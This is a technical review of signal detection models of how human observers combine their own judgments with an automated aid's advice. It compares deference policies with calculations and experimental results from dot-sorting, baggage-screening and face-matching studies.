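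An observer who deferred to the aid on the same number of disagreements, but chose them at random, would be right in only 91.8% of cases. That observer would still overrule the aid on 35 disagreements, but would be right on about 10 of them instead of 25.

If the aid gives only a yes or a no, no other policy available to the observer can do better than the best pair of criteria. The observer knows the aid's verdict and the strength of their own evidence, and the best criteria pick the more likely answer for every combination of the two. A random rule sometimes picks the less likely answer. The non-random rules are all special cases of the model with poorly chosen criteria. Always following the aid means setting the criterion below all possible evidence after a yes and above it after a no, and ignoring the aid means using the same criterion after both.

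The calculation assumes that the aid's verdict changes the observer's criterion but not the quality of the evidence. Meyer and Kuchar state this assumption and also assume that the observer's information is independent of the aid's; shared errors reduce the benefit. They also describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) whose results suggest that people's sensitivity may depend on whether there is an alert, perhaps because an alert prompts them to look more carefully. If so, the model with a single d′ for the observer would leave out part of the aid's effect.

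### Shifting too little

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a "sluggish" version of the strategy, in which the observer shifts the criterion in the right direction after the aid's verdict, but not far enough. The observer therefore overrules the aid on evidence that is too weak. The name comes from "sluggish beta", an older term for people's tendency to adjust their criteria too little when signals are rare or common, or when one kind of error has worse consequences.

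The cost depends on how far short the shift falls. In the running example, different sizes of shift give these results:

| Size of shift | Criteria | Deference rate | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 84.1% | 2.00 |
| A quarter of the best | ±0.33 | 34% | 89.8% | 2.54 |
| Half of the best | ±0.66 | 57% | 93.0% | 2.95 |
| The best | ±1.32 | 83% | 94.9% | 3.27 |
| Twice the best | ±2.64 | 98% | 93.6% | 3.05 |
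| Unlimited (always follows the aid) | ±∞ | 100% | 93.3% | 3.00 |

An observer who shifts the criterion by half the best amount overrules the aid on about 88 disagreements. The aid is right on 45 of these and the observer on 42, so the observer is slightly less accurate than someone who obeys the aid without looking at the bag. To beat the aid alone, the observer would have to shift by at least 53% of the best amount.

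Shifting too far does less harm here because the aid is more sensitive than the observer. An observer who shifts twice as far as necessary misses most of the aid's errors but rarely adds new ones, so the team remains more accurate than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the effect of shifts that were too small or too large for several pairs of observers and aids. They found that deferring too much to an aid much less sensitive than the observer can make the team perform worse than the observer alone. When observer and aid differ widely in sensitivity, only a narrow range of shifts brings any benefit.

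Even a half-sized shift beats a coin flip by more than four percentage points, though the two have similar deference rates (57% and 50%). An observer who shifts this little rejects the aid's advice mostly when their own evidence is fairly strong, and so keeps part of the advantage of the best policy.

### A quick formula for the best attainable d′

Finding the best attainable d′ takes several steps, so Meyer and Kuchar looked for a shortcut. They started from a formula by Pollack and Madans for two detectors that pool their graded evidence instead of verdicts, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. They then subtracted a term for the information lost when the aid reports only yes or no:

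best aided d′ ≈ √(d′_observer² + d′_aid² − 0.3 × d′_observer × d′_aid)

The 0.3 comes from a numerical fit, not a theoretical derivation. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best d′ numerically for many combinations of observer and aid. A coefficient of 0.3024, which they rounded to 0.3, fitted the results best and accounted for 99.7% of the variance. The supplement to *Leaving money on the table* reproduces the formula correctly.

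In the running example, the formula gives √(4 + 9 − 1.8), or 3.35, which is slightly higher than the exact 3.27. When the observer and the aid both have a d′ of 1, it gives 1.30, which matches the exact value. Pooling graded evidence in the running example would give 3.61, so reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or a no lowers the team's d′ by about a third of a unit.

The formula assumes that the aid's criterion maximizes the team's d′. Meyer and Kuchar varied the aid's criterion, adjusted the observer's two criteria to match each setting, and kept the highest result. The unbiased aid in the running example meets this condition, so the difference between 3.35 and 3.27 is approximation error. With a biased aid, the formula can overstate the possible benefit much more. If the aid kept its d′ of 3 but had a criterion of +0.5, the best observer could reach only about 3.13 when signals and noise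 are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. An experimenter who used 3.35 as the standard would wrongly attribute the difference to the observer.

People do not always set an aid's criterion well, either. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) asked participants to choose the criterion of an aid that marked products as faulty or intact. In the first experiment, 72 engineering students knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of error, and could adjust the setting after every ten products. Some also learned how often the aid would mark faulty and intact products as faulty. Others learned how likely a fault was after each of the aid's two verdicts, which is the probability that determines β. Every group in the two experiments chose suboptimal settings, but those who learned how likely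 a fault was after each verdict came closest to the best setting. The participants had no evidence of their own about the products, so the study does not show how people shift their own criterion.

### Early evidence that people shift

Experimenters had begun to compare people's criteria after different cues before Robinson and Sorkin published their model. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 study by Ingleby in which participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. Across three experiments, Ingleby varied how easy the sound was to detect, how valid the cue was and the direction of the cue's bias. Participants used different criteria after different cues, but the difference was clearly smaller than optimal. The exception was a condition with a highly valid cue, in which they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and gave the cue more weight, even though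 the sound alone was still the better source of information.

In Murrell's 1977 study, participants looked for one longer line among 16, arranged in four groups of four. Some cues indicated only that a longer line might be present, and others pointed to a group. Participants again changed their criteria less than they should have, and they benefited only from the cues that pointed to a group. Those cues help people direct their search, a benefit the contingent criterion model does not include.

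The studies that later papers cite most often date from around 2000. In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students ran a simulated production process, judging a continuous visual stimulus with help from a red or green warning light. They partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information, especially when the display combined the warnings with the stimulus. In the model, a worthless aid leaves the odds unchanged, so the observer should not shift the criterion. The students therefore shifted too much when the aid was useless and too little when it was useful.

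A similar experiment the same year had a different result for useless aids. In Maltz and Meyer's *Use of Warnings in an Attentionally Demanding Detection Task* (2001), participants saw a green or red cue before the numbers they had to judge. They tended to ignore cues of little or no validity and rely only on highly valid ones, although the mere presence of cues affected how much risk they took in general. Meyer and Kuchar's later summary of both experiments states that participants continued to respond to worthless warnings, which fits Meyer's results better than Maltz and Meyer's. Both experiments found that people shift too little for a good aid, so that finding is better supported than the claim that they shift too much for a bad one.

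Bartlett and McCarley cite Meyer's study and two others as evidence that people shift their criteria in the right direction, but by less than the optimal amount. In one of the other two, *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The experimenters manipulated the criteria of both the alarm and the person, and how far the two relied on the same information. The other, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), studied combat identification, so the same pattern appears in quite different tasks.

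A later experiment measured shifts against each person's own unaided criterion. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits shown for two seconds. Half the grids contained a 3. In two blocks of 100 trials, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared before the grid. Each aided block followed an unaided block of 40 trials, which supplied the baseline. Participants gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for an error and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

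In two of the four conditions, 90% of red cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of green cues were. Students in both conditions lowered their criteria after a red cue, with no significant difference between the two. In the other two conditions, 90% of green cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of red cues were. Students raised their criteria after a green cue when 95% of red cues were correct, but not when only 75% were. In the contingent criterion model, the best criterion after a green cue depends on how often green cues are correct, not on how often red cues are. When signals and noise are equally common, a green cue that is correct 90% of the time puts the odds of noise at 9 to 1, so the students who did not shift their criteria disregarded good advice.

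Students who used the aids had lower sensitivity (d′) than the best criteria would have given them. The stronger aids were right on 95% of one kind of cue and 90% of the other, and had a d′ of 3.03 on their own. The students who used them averaged 1.18 in the second unaided block and 2.39 in the aided block that followed. Because these students distinguished the digits so poorly without help, even the best criteria would have added almost nothing to the aid's 3.03, so they should have followed the cue nearly every time. The weaker aids, right on 90% of one kind of cue and 75% of the other, had a d′ of 1.93. In the last two blocks, students with those aids averaged 1.41 without cues and 1.46 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. The best criteria would have given them about 2.1.

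These results are strong evidence that people make too little use of a good aid, but weaker evidence that they use it by moving a criterion. Bartlett and McCarley point out that anyone who tends to agree with the aid will appear to have a lower criterion after a yes than after a no, whatever their method. In the running example, an observer who keeps their criterion at 0 and settles disagreements by coin flip would say yes to 92% of knives and 58% of harmless bags after the aid says yes. Putting those rates into the formula for c gives −0.80, and the same calculation after a no gives +0.80. An experimenter would see a shift in the right direction, about 60% as large as the best one, and might conclude that the observer had moved their criterion too little.

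Accuracy and sensitivity would distinguish the coin flipper from an observer who really moved their criterion by 0.80. That observer would be right in 93.9% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the coin flipper. When the aid said yes, the observer's d′ would still be 2, but the coin flipper's would drop to 1.21 because chance decides some of the answers.

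## How the policies compare as the aid's reliability changes

The aid in the running example is right in 93.3% of cases and gives only a yes or a no. Other aids are much less reliable, and some show how strong their evidence is. Both differences affect which policy works best for the observer.

### The ceiling when the aid shares its evidence

In two of their three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley gave participants an aid that added a number to its verdict, such as "Orange 2.14", and told them that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

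Such a number is useful because an aid tends to err when its evidence is close to the midpoint. Suppose the screener's evidence is −0.5, moderately against a knife, and the aid's verdict is yes. A screener who knows only that verdict should answer yes, but the verdict could rest on evidence of 0.3 or of 2.0. If the screener's and the aid's evidence are independent, their log likelihood ratios add, and each equals d′ times the evidence's distance from the midpoint. The screener's evidence contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0. Aid evidence of 0.3 contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the total is −0.1 and the screener should narrowly prefer no. Aid evidence of 2.0 contributes 6.0, so the total is 5.0 and the screener should strongly prefer yes.

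This is optimal weighting. The observer multiplies each judge's evidence by that judge's d′, adds the results and, when signals make up half the cases, answers yes if the total is above zero. To see what the rule achieves, give the two judges any weights a₁ and a₂. The weighted sums for signal and noise cases then have means that lie a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂ apart and a standard deviation of √(a₁² + a₂²). The team's d′ is the first quantity divided by the second, and it is largest when the weights are proportional to the sensitivities. Under uniform weighting, the observer gives both judges the same weight. The two rules yield:

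optimal weighting: d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

uniform weighting: d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2

In the running example these are 3.61 and 3.54, so an observer who doesn't know which judge is better loses very little by using uniform weighting. If the judges are equally sensitive, the two rules are identical. Uniform weighting does worse than the better judge alone only when the weaker judge has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. The 40% threshold in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments on pairs comes from this result.

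In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) tested the same rule on pairs who could not talk. Each person first chose alone between two displays. If the choices differed, the two moved a cursor together through linked handles, and each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Uniform weighting predicts that the ratio of the pair's sensitivity to the better member's rises linearly with the ratio of the weaker member's sensitivity to the better member's, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71 (1/√2). The fitted line had a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.66. Pairs outperformed their better member when the two were similarly sensitive, but did worse than that member when their sensitivities were very different. People seem able to combine graded evidence without putting a number on it, at least with another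 person.

With independent errors, nothing beats optimal weighting, because it gives the likelier answer in light of everything that both judges know.

### Four aids and one observer

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for an observer who is right in 84.1% of cases without help (d′ = 2) and is paired with each of four aids, with d′ values of 0.51, 2.07, 3.00 and 3.50. The figures are calculations, not experimental results, and assume unbiased judges, independent errors and signals in half the cases. The rows for criterion shifts use the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*.

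| Policy | 60% aid | 85% aid | 93.3% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer alone | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Coin flip | 72.1 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| Probability matching | 69.7 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Best decides | 84.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Half-sized criterion shift | 84.5 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 94.8 |
| Best criterion shift | 84.6 | 90.7 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| Uniform weighting | 81.2 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
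| Optimal weighting | 84.9 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 97.8 |

The 60% aid can lower the observer's accuracy much more than it can raise it. A coin flip lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and probability matching by more than 14, while optimal weighting raises it by less than one. Uniform weighting lowers it by 3 points because this aid has only a quarter of the observer's sensitivity. The criterion shifts are safe here because their size depends on the aid's odds of being right, and for a 60% aid the shift is only 0.20.

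An observer who always shifted by the same amount would lose that protection. A shift of 0.66, half the best shift for the 93.3% aid, would be too large for the 60% aid (giving 82.4% correct), slightly too small for the 85% aid (90.4%) and much too small for the 96% aid (93.9%). Meyer's students erred in the same directions, giving too much weight to worthless warnings and too little to good ones.

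Combining evidence helps most when the person and the aid are about equally good. With the 85% aid, the best criterion shift gains 5.7 points over the better of the two alone, and optimal weighting gains 7.5. With the 96% aid, the gains are only about 0.6 and 1.8. Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern in d′. An observer with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally sensitive aid, but only 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the observer reaches 2.06, only 0.06 more than the aid alone.

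When two equally accurate judges disagree, each is right half the time, so only the strength of the evidence can help decide between them. If one judge is far more accurate, the final decision should match that judge's verdict almost every time, and the strength of the other's evidence rarely changes the answer.

For the same reason, an experimenter would learn more about an observer's policy with an 85% aid than with a 93.3% aid. Probability matching, best decides and a half-sized shift all give between 92.7% and 93.3% correct with the better aid. In a block of 100 trials, chance moves a participant's score by about 2.5 points, so nobody could use accuracy to tell these policies apart. With the 85% aid, the half-sized shift scores more than four points higher than the other two.

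### Shifting halfway costs more with a better aid

The best shift grows with the aid's reliability, from 0.20 for the 60% aid to 0.87, 1.32 and 1.59 for the more reliable aids. An observer who always shifts half that far therefore falls short by more as reliability increases. This lowers d′ by 0.01 with the 60% aid, and by 0.16, 0.31 and 0.41 with the others.

The accuracy lost by making half-sized shifts levels off at just under two percentage points, because accuracy is already close to 100%. The difference is clearer in the number of errors. Half-sized shifts produce 15% more errors than the best shifts with the 85% aid and 54% more with the 96% aid. A half-shifter is 4.3 points more accurate than someone who always copies the 85% aid, but 1.2 points less accurate than someone who always copies the 96% aid. An observer could therefore be equally cautious with every aid and still waste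 more of the benefit of the good ones. This fits the finding in *Leaving money on the table* that people fall furthest below the best possible performance when the aid is most reliable.

The observer's own ability matters as much as the aid's. A weaker observer, with a d′ of 1, is correct 69.1% of the time alone. With the 85% aid, this observer's best shift is 1.73 in each direction, which yields 85.5% correct, only half a point more than obeying the aid, the easiest policy. In 1,000 cases, the observer catches about 16 of the aid's 150 errors and wrongly overrules about 11 of its 850 correct verdicts. A shift half that size gives 83.1%, nearly two points worse than obeying. The stronger observer outperforms the same aid by 5.7 points with the best shift and by 4.3 points with half of it.

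### Errors caught and correct advice spoiled

A person who has the final say is often there to catch the machine's mistakes. Every policy that catches some of them also spoils some correct advice, when the observer overrules a verdict that was right. With the 93.3% aid, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Aid's errors caught | Correct advice spoiled | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
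| Observer ignores the aid | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5 |
| Coin flip | 42.1% | 7.9% | 5 |
| Probability matching | 5.6% | 1.1% | 5 |
| Best decides | 0% | 0% | – |
| Half-sized criterion shift | 63.3% | 4.9% | 13 |
| Best criterion shift | 37.5% | 1.0% | 37 |
| Uniform weighting | 70.3% | 2.0% | 35 |
| Optimal weighting | 62.8% | 1.2% | 54 |

In 1,000 cases, a person who overrules 1% of this aid's correct verdicts loses about nine right answers, while correcting 1% of its errors gains less than one. Overruling the aid therefore improves accuracy only if the ratio in the last column is above 14, which is the aid's odds of being right.

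Random deference can't reach the required ratio. Its ratio is always 5.3, the observer's own odds of being right, because changing how often the observer defers scales both percentages by the same factor. The half-sized shift has a ratio of 13, just below the required one, so it does slightly worse than obedience.

If only caught errors count, the coin flipper beats the observer with the best criteria, 42% to 37.5%. But the coin flipper also wrongly overrules nearly eight times as much correct advice. Optimal weighting catches more errors than the coin flipper and wrongly overrules less correct advice. It also catches far more errors than the best criterion shift, while wrongly overruling almost the same amount of correct advice. Most of the aid's errors rest on weak evidence, so an observer who can see how weak the evidence is can tell which advice is more likely to be wrong.

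*Beyond AI advice* describes the same trade-off differently, treating each disagreement as a detection task in which the signal is correct advice. Adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm, so the usual formulas give a d′ for telling good advice from bad and a c for the general reluctance to take it. Someone who defers at random has a d′ of zero. In the running example, the best criteria give a d′ of 1.38 and a c of −0.83, and half-sized shifts give 1.19 and +0.09. The half-shifter is nearly as good at distinguishing right advice from wrong. The main difference is that the best policy strongly favours accepting the aid's verdict, while the half-shifter has almost no bias either way.

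In the paper's model, leaning toward the aid improves performance when the aid is more accurate than the human and can hurt it when the human is more accurate. When the two are equally accurate, favoring neither is best.

### When the observer and the aid make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the observer and the aid err independently. *Beyond AI advice* suggests that people and AI systems often do not. Its ten datasets cover tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The researchers took cases on which one person and the AI disagreed and checked the answer of a second person, who had not seen the AI's verdict. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but disagreed with it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two figures would be about the same, so people evidently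 tend to err on the same cases as the AI.

Random deference and best decides are as accurate as before, but policies that weigh evidence suffer. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the best possible d′ for a team whose members' evidence is correlated. For two judges, the formula reduces to:

d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' evidence within signal cases and within noise cases. When ρ = 0, this becomes the formula for optimal weighting.

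A correlation of 0.5 in the running example raises the number of cases on which both judges are wrong from 11 to about 32 in 1,000, close to the earlier variant with shared difficulties. The table compares accuracy with and without this correlation, after adjusting the best criteria and weights to allow for it:

| Policy | 85% aid, independent | 85% aid, ρ = 0.5 | 93.3% aid, independent | 93.3% aid, ρ = 0.5 |
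|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Best decides | 85.0 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Best criterion shift | 90.7 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Optimal weighting | 92.5 | 88.0 | 96.4 | 93.7 |

With the 85% aid, the observer still gains by combining evidence. With the 93.3% aid, the gain from the best criterion shift falls from 1.6 points to 0.03. The observer should overrule this aid only on evidence beyond 1.86, and would catch about 2% of its errors.

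This is because, under Sorkin's formula, the best weight for the observer is proportional to d′₁ − ρd′₂ and the best weight for the aid to d′₂ − ρd′₁. With ρ = 0.5 these are 0.5 and 2, so the observer's evidence should get a quarter of the aid's weight instead of two thirds. At a correlation of two thirds, the observer's weight reaches zero, and the aid alone is as good as the team. Above that, the best weight is negative, and the observer's evidence is useful mainly for measuring the noise that both judges share. A screener is unlikely to subtract that noise, though a statistician could.

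An observer who doesn't know about the correlation will give their own evidence too much weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own information and the AI's as independent when the two overlap. The model concerns estimates of a quantity, but it separates two problems that also arise in yes-or-no decisions. The AI's information adds less because the person already has part of it, and the person counts the shared part twice.

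In the running example with ρ = 0.5, an observer who kept the old criteria of ±1.32 would be right on 93.2% of cases, as would one who kept the old weights of 2 and 3 for graded evidence. Both would be slightly less accurate than someone who simply copied the aid. With the 85% aid and graded evidence, keeping the old weights would barely reduce accuracy, because the observer and the aid are almost equally accurate and should get nearly equal weights whatever the correlation.

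People may tend to overvalue agreement between correlated sources, which is weaker confirmation than it appears. Sorkin describes experiments in which participants saw estimates from two groups of simulated teammates before deciding. Participants had a small but reliable preference for groups whose members agreed more and were individually more accurate, even when those groups provided no more information overall.

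Elvers and Elrif varied the overlap directly and found that the combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as it increased. The alarm did not always do more good than harm, especially in conditions with more overlap, which they considered more typical of real life. In a recent experiment with a numerical detection task, people used the aid about as efficiently whether the observations were correlated or uncorrelated. The two results are compatible because efficiency is measured relative to the best attainable performance, which correlation can lower.

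### When signals are rare

Rare signals change the comparison differently, because a sensible observer takes their rarity into account before seeing the aid's judgment. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task in which only a fifth of the trials contained a signal. They note that a participant whose attention had lapsed would have made the fewest errors by always guessing no. They also report that people who monitor for infrequent signals commonly become more reluctant to say yes over time, presumably because they adapt to the signals' rarity.

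Suppose, then, that one bag in ten holds a knife and the observer working alone has raised the criterion to the best value, +1.10. The aid stays unbiased and 93.3% reliable. The percentages of correct answers become:

| Policy | Knife in half the bags | Knife in one bag in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Observer alone | 84.1 | 93.0 |
| Coin flip | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| Probability matching | 92.7 | 93.3 |
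| Best decides | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Half-sized criterion shift | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Best criterion shift | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Optimal weighting | 96.4 | 98.1 |

The observer is now almost as accurate as the aid, despite a much lower d′, so under a random policy it hardly matters whose answer is chosen when they disagree. The half-sized shift was slightly worse than obedience when half the bags held knives, but it is now 2.8 points better. An unbiased aid produces many false alarms when knives are rare, and an observer with a high criterion rejects most of them.

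This advantage doesn't require perfect adaptation. An observer who raised the starting criterion only half as far as necessary, to +0.55, and then shifted it by half the best amount would also be right on 96.1% of cases. But an observer who ignored the rarity of knives altogether and shifted from a criterion of 0 would be back at 93.0%.

The both-yes rule, by contrast, becomes less accurate if the observer has already raised the criterion to allow for the rarity of knives, because the rule then corrects for that rarity a second time. In the earlier example, where the observer's own criterion was 0, the rule was right on 96.9% of bags. With a criterion of +1.10, the team's accuracy drops to 94.2%, and it finds only 43% of the knives.

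Percentage correct also doesn't show how the mix of errors changes. Obeying the aid still means about 7 missed knives and 60 false alarms in 1,000 bags. Half-sized shifts lead to 32 missed knives and 7 false alarms, and the best shifts to 17 and 13. An airport that considered a missed knife worse than about two needless searches would prefer a screener who obeys the aid to one who makes half-sized shifts, although the obedient screener makes more errors overall. The criteria listed as best in the table are based on weighting both kinds of error equally, so that airport should also want its screeners to use lower criteria.

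The order of the policies also depends on the aid's criterion. If the designer allowed for the rarity of knives and raised the aid's criterion to its own best value, +0.73, the aid alone would be right on 96.6% of bags. An observer who shifted by half the best amount would be right on 96.4%, again slightly less often than someone who copied the aid, and one who shifted by the full amount would be right on 97.3%.

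## How well aided observers perform against these benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley had people sort orange and blue images with help from an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. Participants were right on about 84% of images on their own and about 90% with the aid. They could have reached 93% by copying the aid's answer every time.

### Three experiments with orange and blue dots

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants, recruited from a university in South Australia. Participants played geologists who sorted samples of a fictional mineral into orange and blue strains. The instructions said that the aid tested each sample's chemistry but sometimes made mistakes, and that participants could disagree with it at any time.

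Each person practised on 50 images without the aid and 50 with it, then judged 100 images in each condition for the analysis. About half did the aided block first. The researchers excluded five people whose unaided d′ was below 0.5, because scores that low suggested they had misunderstood the task. Including them did not change the pattern of results.

In the first experiment, the aid gave a verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, it gave only the verdict. The third experiment repeated the first but added points for correct answers and a running total on the screen.

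In the first experiment, the aid raised the average hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered the false alarm rate from 14% to 10%. The other two experiments gave almost the same figures. d′ rose by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, and by 0.54 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67) when the researchers pooled them.

To see how much larger the gain could have been, the researchers took each participant's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ of 3 and worked out what each policy would have achieved with that pair. They then subtracted the participant's actual aided d′. In the table, a positive number means that participants did worse than the policy would have done:

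| Policy | Experiment 1 (graded advice) | Experiment 2 (verdict only) | Experiment 3 (graded advice, points) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Best criterion shift | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Either-yes | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
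| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

Participants outperformed only the coin flip. Their performance was closest to the probability matching benchmark but probably fell slightly short of it, since the pooled interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.22.

Participants' d′ rose by 0.54 with the aid. The best criterion shift would have raised it by a further 0.69, or 1.23 in total, so participants got about 44% of the benefit available from the aid's bare verdicts. Copying the aid whenever it was the better judge would have raised d′ by 0.83, and participants got about 65% of that gain. The shortfall against copying reflects worse on them, because copying requires no calculation and no knowledge of one's own evidence distributions.

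A designer who knows the d′ of an unaided operator and of a planned aid could roughly forecast their joint performance by assuming probability matching, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest. They do not conclude that people actually match probabilities, because the participants' criteria after each verdict did not fit that policy.

The experiments have some limits. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, most participants were young women, and everyone received the same 10 Australian dollars however well they did. Participants in the third experiment could not exchange their points for anything. The gain in d′ was 0.10 higher with points than without, but the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.47, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect of incentives. Bartlett and McCarley make the same point and add that different feedback might also help.

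### More information from the aid, no better performance

Grading the advice with a number should have made a large difference, since in the running example it raises the best attainable d′ by 0.34. Participants gained 0.48 with the number and 0.55 without it. This difference is well within chance, but the interval around it includes a benefit from the number of at most about 0.27, less than the theoretical 0.34.

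Nobody would expect participants to compute a weighted sum in their heads, and the researchers had not told them how the aid's numbers were distributed. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that participants could have used a much simpler rule, following the aid when its number was high and otherwise relying on their own judgment. Suppose the observer in the running example ignores the aid whenever the number is below 0.5. That happens on about one trial in seven, and on those trials the aid is right only 68% of the time, compared with 84% for the observer. This rule gives 95.6% correct answers, compared with 94.9% for the best possible use of the aid's verdict alone. The cut-off doesn't have to be exact, since a cut-off of 1 would still give 94.6%.

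Some earlier experiments did find that people performed better with graded cues than with yes-or-no cues. Bartlett and McCarley cite one from 1988 that used a four-level alarm, and another in which a search aid ranked possible target locations on five levels. Other experiments, including Wickens and Colcombe's study of cockpit alerts, found no such benefit.

One possible explanation was that the number was hard to interpret. An aid reading of 0.3 means the odds that the verdict is right are only about 2.5 to 1, and a reading of 2.14 means they are about 600 to 1, but nothing on the screen told participants this. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) therefore repeated the dot task in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, showing the 93%-reliable aid's confidence in several formats. In two experiments the aid gave its verdict with the raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating.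 In a third it gave its confidence in words, with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and matched some of the least efficient policies. The likelihood ratio is the most informative of these conditions because it gives the odds directly.

A different kind of task produced a similar result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two plans after an automated adviser had recommended one. People used the recommendation more accurately, and made correct decisions faster, when they were shown the reasoning behind it. Showing a confidence rating for each recommendation did not improve accuracy.

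These findings affect which aid a designer should choose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate AI system can help a person more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the running example, an ideal observer could reach the same 94.9% with an aid that is right 90% of the time and reports its evidence as with a 93.3% aid that gives only verdicts. But the observers in the dot experiments made no measurable use of the graded values, so for people like them the designer would do better to choose the more accurate aid.

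### From dots to bags and faces

People did far worse with an aid in a simulated baggage screening task than in the more artificial dot task, although the aid was 93% reliable in both. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants' performance came closest to the coin flip, the least efficient policy the researchers considered.

Across three experiments, the researchers varied whether the aid's verdict came before or after the image, how certain participants could be about what they were looking for, and how often a knife was present. Performance was similar in all three. The timing result is especially useful because the contingent criterion model assumes the verdict arrives before the observer examines the evidence, and observers who had already formed an opinion might have held on to it more firmly.

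Another baggage-screening experiment, in Bartlett (2018), *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, varied the kind of error that a 95%-reliable aid tended to make. Bartlett found no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt people's performance more than its misses, although earlier work had suggested they would.

Face matching is a harder test of the benchmarks because the aid in these studies imitated a real product. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport officer must. They based the aid's verdicts on those of a real face recognition network but added some errors for participants to catch. People were more accurate with the aid in all five experiments, but on average they never matched the accuracy of the aid alone. They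 overturned correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, later compared the data with the same family of policies and found that people's performance was closest to that of the least efficient ones.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) gives figures that allow a rough comparison with the coin-flip benchmark. It combines data from 101 people in two of the original experiments. They were right on 75.8% of pairs alone and on 85.0% with an aid that was itself right on 97.6%. Settling every disagreement with a coin flip would have given 86.7%, slightly better than these people did on average.

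They did better in a new experiment with 160 people recruited online. Each judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with an aid that was right on 38 of them. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, or about 36.5 pairs out of 40. Here a coin flip would have given 88.6% and probability matching 94.4%, so the participants were between the two:

| Task | Alone | With the aid | Aid alone | Share of the aid's lead gained |
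|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, experiment 1 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| Faces, 101 people | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 42% |
| Faces, 160 people | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 71% |

The last column shows how often someone would have to defer to the aid at random to be equally accurate. It is 50% for a coin flip and 100% for someone who always copies the aid. The participants' actual rate of deferring may differ, because people who choose well when to defer can gain more accuracy from fewer changes of mind.

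Lack of information cannot explain the whole shortfall in the new face experiment. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 95%, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not pick out that figure at the end. However, participants received feedback on only three example pairs, whereas those in the dot task learned the answer on every trial. Aided accuracy also varied widely between participants, from 60% to 100%. A few people got every pair right, accepting all 38 of the aid's correct verdicts and rejecting both wrong ones.

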